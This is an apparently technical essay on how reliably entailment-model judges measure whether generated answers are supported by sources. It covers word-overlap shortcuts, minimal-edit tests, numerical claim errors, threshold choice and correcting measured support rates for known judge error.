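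Some HANS sentences are awkward. Crowdworkers got only 76% of a sample right, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so their mistakes don't seem to come from treating shared words as a sign of entailment.

MNLI offers some narrow practice with negation. In 133 of the 261 pairs that contradict the shortcut, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning that a missing "not" means contradiction, while still treating shared words as evidence of entailment everywhere else. That rule doesn't help when the premise casts doubt on a statement without negating it. "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" does not entail that the lawyer saw the banker, but BERT rejected only 22% of such hypotheses. When the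 premise began with an adverb such as "probably", it rejected 8%. A generated answer can make the same mistake by stating a reported or tentative claim as plain fact.

The problem seems to come more from the training data than from the model. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT trained on this larger set did very well on new HANS pairs, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, to 84.4%.

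They also left some templates out of training to test whether BERT could generalize to them. BERT rejected all the hypotheses with swapped roles, even when it had trained on none. But when they left out the entailed passive sentences, it got every one of those wrong. For example, it did not classify "The tourists supported the authors" as following from "The authors were supported by the tourists". The passive examples that remained in training were all non-entailed, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, which was to reject any hypothesis with a passive premise.

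### Why generated answers invite this mistake

Language models that answer from documents reuse much of the documents' wording. Chen and colleagues also found that the models' answers tend to follow the documents' order of information. Most copied sentences are supported, so a judge that relies on shared words will usually be right about them. It fails when a model combines words from the documents into a claim the documents don't support.

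In one SALAD example, someone asks how seismologists distinguish natural earthquakes from human-caused ones. The documents explain that explosions, such as nuclear tests, generate larger P waves (the fastest seismic waves) relative to S waves than earthquakes do, and that they generate proportionally smaller surface waves. One sentence of the answer says that natural earthquakes produce "larger P waves and smaller Surface waves compared to nuclear tests". Eleven of that sentence's fourteen words appear in the two document sentences that make these points, and the other three are "natural", "and" and "to". But the answer attributes the explosions' features to earthquakes, much as a swapped-role sentence in HANS attributes one person's action to another.

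Chen and colleagues examined a sample of unsupported sentences from answers written with documents, and classified 14% as wrong combinations of this kind. Invented facts were far more common (72%), and one sentence could have both faults. Wrong combinations were relatively more frequent in WebGPT's answers, which stayed closest to their documents.

ALBERT's results on SALAD fit this explanation, since it missed a much larger share of the unsupported sentences in WebGPT's answers than it did overall. Chen and colleagues did not test whether shared wording caused the difference, and WebGPT wrote too few unsupported sentences to be sure.

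### Which of these errors VitaminC covers

VitaminC includes many examples of swapped entities. In samples of 100 claims from each part, 23% of the claims from real revisions and 58% of the synthetic ones concern an entity, such as who held a title. Because the annotators avoided copying phrases, supported claims share only slightly more word pairs with their evidence than refuted ones do, so a model gains little by relying on shared words. But VitaminC probably contains few claims that copy their evidence as closely as generated answers do.

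Wikipedia editors usually correct a fact by replacing words, not by swapping the subject and object. Schuster and colleagues found indirect evidence that these two kinds of edit require different skills. PAWS is a dataset of Wikipedia sentences altered by swapping words or by translating them into another language and back. People labelled whether each altered sentence kept its original meaning. An ALBERT-base model trained on PAWS reached an F1 of 93.4 on the PAWS test set. Schuster and colleagues then had the model decide which Wikipedia edits changed a fact.

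| Method | AUROC (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (how much of the sentence changed) | 71.3 | 63.6 |
| ALBERT-base trained on PAWS | 72.2 | 60.5 |
| ALBERT-base trained on VitaminC edits, changed words only | 89.9 | 81.2 |
| ALBERT-base trained on VitaminC edits, full sentences | 92.0 | 83.2 |

Training on swapped words was barely more useful than measuring the size of the edit, and by F1 it was worse. The third row suggests why. A model given only the changed words did nearly as well as one given both full sentences, so the new words themselves usually reveal a factual edit. That clue is missing when "The council sued the builder" becomes "The builder sued the council", because the edit adds no new words.

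Schuster and colleagues did not test a VitaminC model on PAWS, so its accuracy on swapped words could be higher than this comparison suggests. HANS also showed that training on other templates can teach a model to handle swapped roles. But there is no good reason to assume that training on VitaminC stops the judge from accepting sentences like the one about earthquakes.

### One small change to a summary

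Tests with minimal edits show more directly how a judge handles a text that is almost right. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to introduce a single error into human-written summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The workers had to make a specified type of error in 693 of the 889 resulting pairs and could choose the type in the other 196. Some of the edits change quantities or dates.

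A scoring method counts as consistent on a pair if it gives the edited summary a lower score than the original. The table compares SummaC with two methods that don't use an entailment model. ROUGE-2 measures how many word pairs a summary shares with the article. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the article. The figures are percentages for the 693 specified errors.

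| | SummaC | ROUGE-2 | QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent when the error uses information from the article | 70.3 | 57.1 | 84.7 |
| Consistent when the error adds outside information | 74.0 | 77.7 | 88.1 |
| Consistent when a pronoun or other reference is wrong | 46.9 | 72.5 | 70.4 |
| Consistent on all edits | 68.4 | 67.2 | 84.0 |
| AUROC | 55.9 | 53.2 | 71.5 |

SummaC did barely better overall than ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, but it failed on different summaries. ROUGE-2 scored about 21 points lower when the error used information from the article than when it didn't. SummaC scored only 4 points lower, so trusting shared words can't fully explain its poor result. SummaC did worst on wrong references. In one practice example for the workers, "It was found in Saltford", about a coin, becomes "He was found in Saltford". SummaC scores each summary sentence separately,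 and this sentence alone doesn't show that "he" is a coin.

Some of the errors that workers chose themselves were subtler. In an article about a burglary, the thieves enter through an elevator shaft that several businesses use. One worker changed the summary's "communal" elevator shaft to "private", and SummaC did not score the edited summary lower. Recognizing the error requires knowing that a shaft used by several businesses isn't private.

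The low AUROC matters more for grading than the consistency figure. Suppose a method scores one article's original summary 0.9 and its edited version 0.8, and scores another article's original summary 0.7 and its edited version 0.6. The method is consistent on both pairs, but no threshold accepts both originals and rejects both edits, because the first edit scores higher than the second original. A judge of real answers has only one version of each, so its scores need to be comparable across passages.

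BUMP may exaggerate the problem for a grader who scores each sentence separately. SummaC averages its sentence scores, so one wrong sentence has a limited effect on the summary's score. Some of the original summaries may also have contained errors, which would lower the AUROC of even a perfect judge. On machine-generated summaries from the same news sources, SummaC's AUROC was 80.9%.

### Training on plausible false summaries

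If the training data cause the shortcut, adding realistic errors should weaken it. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) created such errors automatically in *FALSESUM*. They removed parts of news summaries and trained T5 to restore them using actions, and the people or things involved, extracted from the articles. They then withheld the correct pieces, so T5 had to fill the gaps with wrong ones. In one summary, two Pennsylvania judges pleaded guilty to federal fraud charges. The false version was "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". For other examples, T5 had to invent details that weren't in the article.

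Utama and colleagues added 100,000 examples from each of several datasets to MNLI and trained RoBERTa-base on the result. They tested it on four sets of news summaries, three scored by balanced accuracy and one by how often the model ranked a correct summary first. The table gives the average.

| Added to MNLI | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.4 |
| ANLI | 53.2 |
| DocNLI, which includes news summaries with replaced words and sentences | 55.4 |
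| FactCC's data, with errors made by fixed rules | 69.0 |
| Falsesum | 74.2 |

Scoring the article sentence by sentence reached 66.6% without extra data, so part of Falsesum's gain probably came from training on long premises. Length can't explain its lead over FactCC's data, which come from the same news articles. FactCC's rules negate sentences and swap names, and training on such errors seems to prepare a model poorly for subtler ones. In BUMP, the FactCC model was consistent on only 59.5% of the specified edits and 48.0% of the free ones.

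Utama and colleagues sorted one test set into five groups by how much wording each summary shared with its article. The Falsesum model did better than the model trained on FactCC's data in every group, and its lead was greatest in a group with very high overlap. In that group, the model trained on FactCC's data scored close to 50%, mainly because it accepted false summaries.

Removing the errors built from the article's own information lowered the average by 5.0 points, while removing invented details lowered it by 2.2. Breaking up the pairs, so that the model received only one version of each summary, true or false, lowered it by only 1.1 points. At least for news summaries, the kind of error seems to matter more than the pairing.

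In a manual check of 200 Falsesum summaries labelled false, only 86% of those built from the article and 81% of those with invented details were actually false. The labels can also be partly predicted from the wording. A RoBERTa model that received only the summaries told true from false 69.4% of the time, well below the 82.2% it reached on FactCC's data.

Developers now also train language-model judges on deliberate errors. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) generates summaries with and without errors and has a language model judge each sentence and explain its verdict. The model then trains on the judgments that match the expected label. If an intended error leaves a sentence true, as often happened in Falsesum, this filter would keep judgments that wrongly call the sentence false and discard the correct ones.

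Language-model judges have done well on ordinary summaries, though these test the shortcuts less directly than minimal edits do. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) compared two GPT-4o judges with the smaller specialized models AlignScore and MiniCheck, and with QAFactEval. The GPT-4o judge that checks each sentence for specific types of error agreed best with people in four of six kinds of text, including reports and meetings. But results vary with the language model used. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested judges on short highlights of hotel descriptions and reviews, some language models marked too many errors and others too few.

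## Why does the judge miss wrong numbers?

An answer with a wrong number may match the passage in every other word, so the correct verdict depends on the number alone. Nearly half of VitaminC's real claims involve quantities, so a judge trained on it should handle numbers better than one trained only on MNLI. However, the tests below didn't use the ALBERT judge. They used related models, some older and some far larger.

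### Five kinds of numerical claim

In the passage, the Eskwater bridge opened in 1931, a flood damaged it in 1974, and it stayed closed for fourteen months. All five answers below follow from this, but a judge has to confirm each one in a different way.

| What the judge has to do | Answer | Does VitaminC train it? |
|---|---|---|
| Match a value | The flood came in 1974. | Partly, since annotators avoided copying values |
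| Compare a value with a bound | The bridge stayed closed for more than ten months. | Yes, often |
| Accept a rounded value | The bridge opened around 1930. | Rarely, judging by the published examples |
| Convert units or dates | The bridge stayed closed for a year and two months. | Rarely, judging by the published examples |
| Add or subtract values from different sentences | The bridge was at least 42 years old when the flood damaged it. | No, since the evidence is a single sentence |

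VitaminC has so many bounds because Schuster and colleagues suggested them to annotators as a way to avoid copying figures. Bounds also work for dates. One edit moved the first identified COVID-19 case from December 2019 to 17 November 2019, and the claim is that the outbreak was identified before December. To judge that claim, a model has to put the dates in order but not count the days between them.

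There is no agreed rule for how much rounding is acceptable. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025), a test of language models on claims with edited numbers, counts "about 1000 dollars" as a correct restatement of 1,025 dollars. The checker built for *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019), a collection of tests for numerical entailment, lets "about" cover 2% either way, so it would reject the same claim because 1,025 falls outside the range of 980 to 1,020.

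Subtracting years can also give the wrong age even when the arithmetic is right. A bridge that opened in December 1931 would have been only 42 years old in January 1974, although 1974 minus 1931 is 43. A judge that accepted "43 years old" would be going slightly beyond the passage.

### Suspected causes

The judge may miss wrong numbers partly because of how the model splits them. ALBERT can break a long number into several word pieces, and it can break two numbers of similar size in different places. For example, a vocabulary might hold 1974 as one piece but break 1973 into 19 and 73.

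Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, tested whether this matters. They trained a small network to pick the largest of five numbers of similar size, using only BERT's vectors for those numbers. With integers up to 9,999, it was right 52% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Models that read text character by character did better, and BERT also did poorly on decimals. A judge could do better than 52%, because training it also adjusts the encoder, which this test kept fixed.

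Models can also have trouble with numbers of unfamiliar size. Wallace and colleagues tested how well a question-answering model could find the largest or smallest value in a passage. Its F1 fell from 67.7 to 32.0 when they multiplied the passage's numbers by random factors between 11 and 100.

ALBERT's own vectors are more encouraging for small numbers. Wennberg and Henter (2024), in *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, found that the vectors for 1 to 100 lie roughly in order of size. Numerals and number words form separate clusters, but both are ordered by size in the same direction, which should help a model connect "14" with "fourteen". Larger numbers lie closer together, roughly as on a logarithmic scale, where 1 and 2 are as far apart as 40 and 80, and 79 and 80 nearly coincide. The study covered only numbers that ALBERT stores as single pieces, which excludes decimals and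 figures like Beaverton's population.

Larger language models may store numbers differently. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate representation for each digit, which would explain why the models tend to get individual digits wrong rather than give answers close to the right value. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) cites evidence that these models also encode an integer's value on a logarithmic scale, and a model could contain both representations.

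If word pieces are the main problem, a different notation might help. *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?* (2020) describes a version of BERT trained on numbers in scientific notation, so that 314.1 became the digits 3141, a marker and the exponent 2. The exponent gives the number's order of magnitude directly, and the model did about as well as ordinary BERT on standard language tasks. However, a developer can't add this notation to an existing ALBERT judge without pretraining the encoder again.

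The other two suspected causes concern training. A wrong number usually leaves the rest of a sentence intact, so a model that relies on shared words is likely to accept it. A model may also learn little about numbers from standard entailment data. Ravichander and colleagues cite a study in which mismatched numbers accounted for 29% of the contradictions found in Wikipedia and Google News. The share was 8.8% in an older entailment dataset, and another study traced only 4% of leading models' errors to numerical reasoning. A model can evidently score well on such data even if it handles numbers badly.

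### What the tests found

EQUATE contains five sets of sentence pairs, three from real text and two artificial. In one artificial set, a premise might be that a company employs 100 men, and the hypothesis that it employs fewer than 700. In the other, a premise might be that Gary has 73 dollars and spends 55, and the hypothesis gives the amount left. Ravichander and colleagues tested models trained on MNLI, including BERT and the first version of OpenAI's GPT. They compared these with Q-REAS, a rule-based program that extracts the quantities and calculates with them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

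| Test set | Commonest label every time | GPT | BERT | Q-REAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older entailment pairs with quantities | 57.8 | 68.1 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| News articles and summaries | 50.7 | 72.2 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| Economics headlines from Reddit | 58.4 | 52.4 | 49.6 | 50.8 |
| Comparisons with a bound | 33.3 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 63.3 |
| Addition, subtraction and similar sums | 50.0 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 71.5 |

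On the two artificial sets, where the numbers matter most, GPT and BERT did at best a little better than guessing. Their good results on news presumably come from understanding the surrounding language. ALBERT and VitaminC did not exist yet. VitaminC's bounds would probably help with the fourth row but not much with the fifth.

Ravichander and colleagues also took news pairs in which the premise entailed the hypothesis and changed one number in the hypothesis. For example, one article says that a crash killed 79 people and injured some 170, and the changed hypothesis says that it killed 80. GPT's accuracy was 72.04% on the unchanged pairs and 51.18% on the 218 changed ones.

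The second figure understates how well GPT would do as a judge that gives only a yes or a no. In 42.7% of its errors, GPT labelled a changed pair neutral when the right label was contradiction. A grader who merges the two labels would count those verdicts as correct rejections. By that measure, GPT accepted about 28% of the wrong numbers, which is still far too many for a judge whose other verdicts depend on the same scores.

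More recent tests use general-purpose language models and longer evidence. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty took claims that professional fact-checkers had rated true, changed a number to make each one false, and gave the model the claim with the evidence. GPT-4o-mini accepted 43% of the altered claims when they raised the number by 10% and wrote it in words, and 32% when they changed it by 40% or 50% and put "about" in front. The first edit was smaller and also changed the notation, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made the claims harder to recognize as false.

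Whether some of these acceptances count as errors depends on how strict the reader is. In one, the figure was $330,000 in the claim and $300,000 in the evidence, and a model described the difference as a minor discrepancy. When its prompt included examples of wrong numbers, the model described the same difference as a significant mismatch.

Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, repeated the test with newer models and trained some of their own. They used models from the open Qwen3 family, including one with 8 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion. The smaller one has about ten times as many parameters as ALBERT-xlarge. The first column of figures gives the percentage of true claims that each model accepted, and the others give the percentage of false versions it rejected.

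| Model | True claims accepted | Wrong number in other notation | Wrong range | Random number | Negative number | Number hidden by # signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78 | 86 | 93 | 90 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 86 | 92 | 92 | 54 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86 | 70 | 82 | 87 | 27 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on unedited claims | 96 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on edited claims too | 93 | 96 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
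| Qwen3-0.6B, trained on edited claims too | 85 | 77 | 79 | 95 | 100 | 100 |

The last two columns matter little for judging answers, because a text generator rarely replaces a figure with # signs or turns a 5% profit into −5% by mistake. They also account for most of the gap in the paper's main comparison, where its best models rejected over 97% of false versions and GPT-5.4 Pro rejected 74%. GPT-5.4 Pro rejected between 86% and 93% of the more plausible errors, but it also rejected more than a fifth of the true claims. Neither GPT-5.4 Pro nor Gemini 2.5 Flash was among the newest models by late 2026.

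The fourth row is the most relevant to entailment judges. Training on ordinary claims made Qwen3-8B better at accepting true claims but much worse at spotting wrong numbers. Aarnes and Setty conclude that ordinary training teaches a model to confirm a claim's surface form instead of checking it. Since the edited claims keep nearly all the wording of the true ones, the model may even have learned which claims sound true without using the evidence much. MNLI contains similar shortcuts.

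Numbers close to the right one were also the hardest to judge. On a mix of true and false claims, untrained Qwen3-8B was right 88% of the time when an edit had changed the number by up to 10%, and 97% of the time when an edit had changed it by more than 100%.

### Answers that kept the old value

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) wanted to measure how often a language model cites a passage but answers from memory, and whether an entailment model could detect this. They tested the entailment model on wrong numbers almost by accident.

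They took 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset of factual questions with long answers, and gave the language model five retrieved passages for each. Where a number appeared in both the answer and the passages, they replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the new answer contained the false number, the model had followed the passages, and if it kept the original, the model must have answered from memory. They discarded questions that already contained the number and set aside answers that fitted neither description.

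For a question about who plays Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the edited passages gave the year as 1952, but the language model Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages. For a question about the first iPhone, the same model followed the edited passages and dated the phone to June 29, 1967.

Across six language models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the classified answers came from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the new year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 8.2% when it was 18 to 40 years away, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years away. So the rate partly measures how readily a model rejects an implausible date, which can be good behavior.

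An early version of the experiment replaced numbers in the passages but not in their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could still show the right year after its text was changed to 2029. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. Three annotators later checked 120 answers from a larger Qwen model, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 82.8% of cases that could be compared. Most disagreements were over answers that repeated the false number but also objected to it.

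Abbas and colleagues then scored the new answers against the edited passages with a DeBERTa entailment model. For each answer, they first kept the highest score across all the retrieved passages. AUROC here is the chance that an answer from memory scores lower than an answer from the passages, and guessing would give 0.5. AUROC ranged from 0.452 to 0.553 across the six language models, and every interval included 0.5.

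Scoring the answers from Qwen2.5-7B against only the passage each one cited gave an AUROC of 0.532, with an interval from 0.415 to 0.646.

| Answers from Qwen2.5-7B with a citation | From memory | From the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 35 | 373 |
| Cited passage contains the answer's value | 0% | 96.5% |
| Average entailment score | 0.329 | 0.214 |

The unsupported answers, which came from memory, scored higher on average than the supported ones, even though an AUROC slightly above 0.5 means they tended to rank a little lower. Both can be true if a few unsupported answers received very high scores, which is quite possible with only 35 of them.

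### Did the citations support the answers?

Abbas and colleagues argue that the entailment model was bound to fail because a citation picked to fit a remembered answer does entail that answer, so a support check rightly passes it. This is a good argument about ordinary retrieval, where the remembered and retrieved facts are usually the same.

It doesn't fit their own experiment. They removed the original number from every passage, and elsewhere in the paper they say these citations cannot support the answers. A cited passage that dates the film to 1952 does not entail that it came out in 1977. An accurate judge should have rejected nearly all 35 answers from memory and accepted most of the others, giving an AUROC close to 1.

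Checking only whether the cited passage contains the answer's number would have given an AUROC of about 0.98. The comparison favors this check, because Abbas and colleagues created the two groups by replacing that number. Still, it shows that the cited passages contained enough information to tell most of the answers apart, and the DeBERTa model used little or none of it.

Insensitivity to numbers is therefore a better explanation than theirs, but it can't be the full explanation. Answers that followed from the passages scored only 0.214 on average, so the judge apparently rejected most of the supported answers too. It compared each answer with a whole passage, and other small entailment models trained on MNLI have done badly at that.

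Facts the entailment model learned in training could also have affected its scores. Many answers that followed the edited passages were absurd, like the 1967 iPhone, while the answers from memory were often true. MNLI's labels allow for world knowledge, so a model trained on them could give true statements higher scores regardless of the passage. A cleaner test would score the same answer against the original passage and the edited one. If the score barely changed, the judge would be insensitive to the number. Abbas and colleagues instead compared different answers.

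They repeated the test with other entailment models, but apparently only with the highest score over all the passages. Besides the original DeBERTa-v3-base, they used DeBERTa-v3-large, RoBERTa-base and a DeBERTa labelled "MNLI-F", which seems to be the one they describe as trained on more inference data. The 24 results averaged 0.532, which is by coincidence the same figure as in the test on cited passages. The highest result, 0.650, came from a language model with only six answers from memory.

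The paper doesn't describe any of the four as trained on VitaminC. This gap matters because VitaminC's contrastive pairs closely resemble this experiment. The ALBERT judge might do much better on these 408 answers, though its training pairs had a single sentence as evidence, not a whole passage.

### Comparing the values separately

One remedy is to leave language to the entailment model and numbers to a program. Q-REAS shows how this can work:

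1. It finds each quantity and records its value, its unit and what it refers to. "374m" becomes 374,000,000, and "fewer than 10 apples" becomes a range that ends at 10.
2. It pairs quantities that can be compared. Seven American soldiers and four Iraqi policemen do not form a pair.
3. It looks for a sum that produces the number in the hypothesis. If someone had three apples and gave one away, 3 − 1 justifies "two apples".
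4. It accepts the hypothesis only if every quantity in it has a justification.

Q-REAS was right on 98.1% of the news pairs with a changed number and 75.36% of the same kind of pairs without the change, so it rejected about a quarter of the correct ones. It detects wrong numbers much better than GPT did, but it judges everything else poorly. If the premise says two people were injured, it could accept that two people carried out the attack, because the numbers and units match. It also fails to connect the ages 16 and 17 with "two teen suspects", which requires counting as well as knowing what a teenager is.

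Ravichander and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches but did not test a combination. Judging by their figures, requiring both to accept an answer would probably reject many correct ones. If the errors of GPT and Q-REAS were independent, fewer than 1% of the changed numbers would pass both, but only about 54% of the correct ones would. It is probably better to use a value check to flag answers for review by a person or a stronger model.

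A simpler program that only searches for matching digits also makes mistakes. Abbas and colleagues report that their code found "1982" inside "1982-83" and took "000" from "4,000", and they recommend a parser that recognizes types of value. Exact matching would also reject "more than 90K" when the passage gives 91,757. Some numerical claims, such as "traffic has doubled", contain no digits. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) uses word patterns to find invented quantities in financial text. It notes that its list of patterns misses some implicit claims, and it treats its counts as lower bounds.

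### Training on changed numbers

The other main remedy is to train the judge on examples with wrong numbers. This can work well even for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, as the table of Qwen3 results shows, but it depends heavily on the choice of examples. When Aarnes and Setty trained Qwen3-8B on only original claims and random replacements, it rejected 94% of wrong ranges but accepted only 18% of true claims in which a correct range had replaced the exact number. It had apparently learned to tend to reject rewritten numbers whether or not they were correct, so the training data also needs correct restatements.

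Even the model trained on all six kinds of edit had trouble with numbers. Aarnes and Setty tested it on 5,227 contrastive pairs from VitaminC in which the two versions of the evidence differ by a number. The table shows the results as percentages. The last column shows how the models did on the edited fact-checking claims, whose evidence has a median length of 535 words, compared with 26 for VitaminC.

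| Qwen3-8B trained on | Both versions judged correctly | Refuting version wrongly accepted | Accuracy on edited fact-checking claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither dataset | 84.25 | 8.4 | not reported |
| Edited fact-checking claims | 54.45 | 31.5 | 97.52 |
| VitaminC | 96.56 | 2.5 | 80.86 |
| Both | 97.15 | 1.7 | 98.20 |

Training on edited claims made the model worse on VitaminC. For example, it labeled the claim that a film grossed more than $25 million as supported by evidence that the film grossed $24.9 million. In its training examples, claims were usually true when their number was close to the one in the evidence, so the model had learned to check whether the two numbers were similar. That check doesn't work when a claim gives an upper or lower limit, because a number can be close to the limit but on the wrong side of it.

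A prompt that explicitly warned against this mistake recovered only part of the loss, raising the share of pairs judged correctly from 54.45% to 69.16%. Asking the model to extract and compare the quantities step by step lowered the share to 46.15%. The model didn't write out the steps, because it had been trained to give only a verdict.

The VitaminC results show that the ALBERT judge's training data can teach a model to compare numbers with bounds. It is less clear how much of this a model with 60 million parameters can learn. Adding examples with long passages may also help, because Qwen3-8B reached only 80.86% on the fact-checking claims when trained on VitaminC alone. That shortfall may come partly from the length of the evidence and partly from unfamiliar kinds of edit. Neither MNLI nor VitaminC is known to teach unit conversion or date arithmetic, and Aarnes and Setty caution that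 their results may not extend to these tasks.

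## How far can a measured support rate be trusted?

A support rate of 70% means the judge accepted 70 of every 100 answer sentences. The true rate may be higher or lower, because the judge rejects some supported sentences and accepts some unsupported ones. The threshold, the judge and the system being graded all affect how far these errors cancel out.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold makes a judge accept fewer unsupported sentences but also reject more supported ones. Suppose a judge scores ten sentences, eight of which are supported, so the true support rate is 80%. The supported sentences have entailment scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.83, 0.72, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.12, and the two unsupported ones score 0.44 and 0.03.

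| Threshold | Supported sentences accepted | Unsupported sentences accepted | Measured support rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 60% | 87.5% |
| 0.4 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 70% | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 80% | 68.8% |
| 0.1 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 90% | 75.0% |

A threshold of 0.5 gives the highest balanced accuracy but understates the support rate by 20 points. At 0.2 the measured rate is exactly right, but only because one false acceptance cancels one false rejection. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported sentences equal weight, while a support rate weights them by how common they are, so the best threshold for one can be poor for the other.

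*Verify with Caution* (2025) found the same conflict in real data. It used labelled claims from one of six systems to choose a threshold, then estimated the error rates of the other five. Choosing the threshold that made the measured rate correct on the first system consistently improved these estimates, while choosing the one with the highest balanced accuracy made them worse.

Chen and colleagues tried eleven thresholds from 0.01 to 0.7 for each judge on SALAD, the dataset of labelled long answers, and kept the one with the highest F1. The best thresholds were 0.03 for T5, 0.1 for a RoBERTa trained on sentence pairs, 0.2 for ALBERT and 0.5 for a RoBERTa trained on whole documents. The first three judges compared each answer sentence with one document sentence at a time. Their thresholds may be so low because a single document sentence often supports only part of an answer sentence and so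 gets a low score.

Chen and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test sentences because the dataset was too small to set some aside. Luck probably added little to the scores, since they compared only eleven candidates on 3,857 sentences. The scores gained more because each threshold fits SALAD's mix of supported and unsupported sentences, which a grader without labels wouldn't know.

It is sounder to set the threshold on a validation set and apply it unchanged to a separate test set, as *QAFactEval* (2021) does. *TRUE* reports AUROC, which requires no threshold, but that doesn't help a grader who needs one.

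The best threshold also depends on the text. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) compared the best thresholds for CNN news summaries and for XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries. For every method tested, the average best threshold was higher on CNN, so any single threshold is likely to do badly on at least one of the two. But in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), moving a threshold from one dataset to another lowered F1 by at most 0.028 when the method for scoring claims stayed the same, though moving it between scoring methods lowered F1 much more.

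Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a much larger difference between datasets. They chose the entailment threshold so that at least one supporting passage would pass for 90% of supported claims. With the same DeBERTa model, that threshold was about 0.08 on VitaminC and 0.60 on FEVER. Their target was stricter than a good F1, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, a new judge needs a new threshold, and the existing threshold should at least be checked before it is used on a new kind of text.

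### Correcting for known error rates

Once the threshold is fixed, two numbers describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of supported statements that it accepts, and specificity is the share of unsupported ones that it rejects. The measured rate combines correct and false acceptances:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

In the chat test by Santhanam and colleagues, the ALBERT-base model trained on MNLI and VitaminC accepted 48.5% of the supported replies (its sensitivity) and 12.4% of the unsupported ones (a specificity of 87.6%). If 85% of a chatbot's replies are supported, the measured rate will be 0.85 × 0.485 + 0.15 × 0.124 = 0.431, or about 43%.

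Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

measured rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chatbot, this is (0.431 + 0.876 − 1) / (0.485 + 0.876 − 1) = 0.307 / 0.361 = 0.85. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges, and it works the same way for entailment models.

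Lee and colleagues also show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The bias is zero when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). The table compares the chat judge with the ALBERT-xlarge judge, which accepted about 90% of supported sentences and rejected about 65% of unsupported ones on SALAD.

| True support rate | Measured by the chat judge | Measured by the SALAD judge |
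|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.6% | 46.0% |
| 50% | 30.5% | 62.5% |
| 85% | 43.1% | 81.8% |
| 95% | 46.7% | 87.3% |

The crossover is at 19% for the chat judge and 78% for the SALAD judge. If a system's true support rate were 50%, the chat judge would measure it about 20 points too low and the SALAD judge 12.5 points too high.

The formula's denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. It is 0.36 for the chat judge, so a difference of ten points between two systems shrinks to 3.6 points in the measured rates. The correction restores the full difference, but it also multiplies the sampling error by 2.8.

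A measured error rate of zero is especially hard to interpret, because a judge can report zero either when nothing went wrong or when it misses every failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined language-model judges of agents that carry out transactions for customers. In its main batch of conversations, the judge reported no failures. The paper concludes that, without human labels, such a result puts no limit on the true failure rate.

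### When error rates differ between systems

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the answers used to measure those rates. SALAD shows how this assumption can fail. When GPT-3.5 and Alpaca were given the same documents, people labelled 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences and 61% of Alpaca's as supported, a gap of 24 points. The T5 judge labelled 73.5% and 59.8% as supported, a gap of about 14 points. The comparison is slightly inexact because T5 graded answers to all 271 questions, while people labelled answers to a random 100 of them.

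The gap can be smaller even when the error rates are the same. A judge with a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 75% on both systems would have produced both of T5's figures. But these rates don't fit the third system, WebGPT. People found 95% of its sentences supported, and T5's figure was 91.1%. With the same error rates, the formula converts 91.1% to an impossible true rate of 116%.

Chen and colleagues did not publish T5's error rates for each system, but its accuracy and F1 on the labelled sentences imply them:

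| Answers by | Supported, according to people | Supported, according to T5 | T5's sensitivity | T5's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 95% | 91.1% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85% | 73.5% | 84% | 66% |
| Alpaca | 61% | 59.8% | 91% | 75% |

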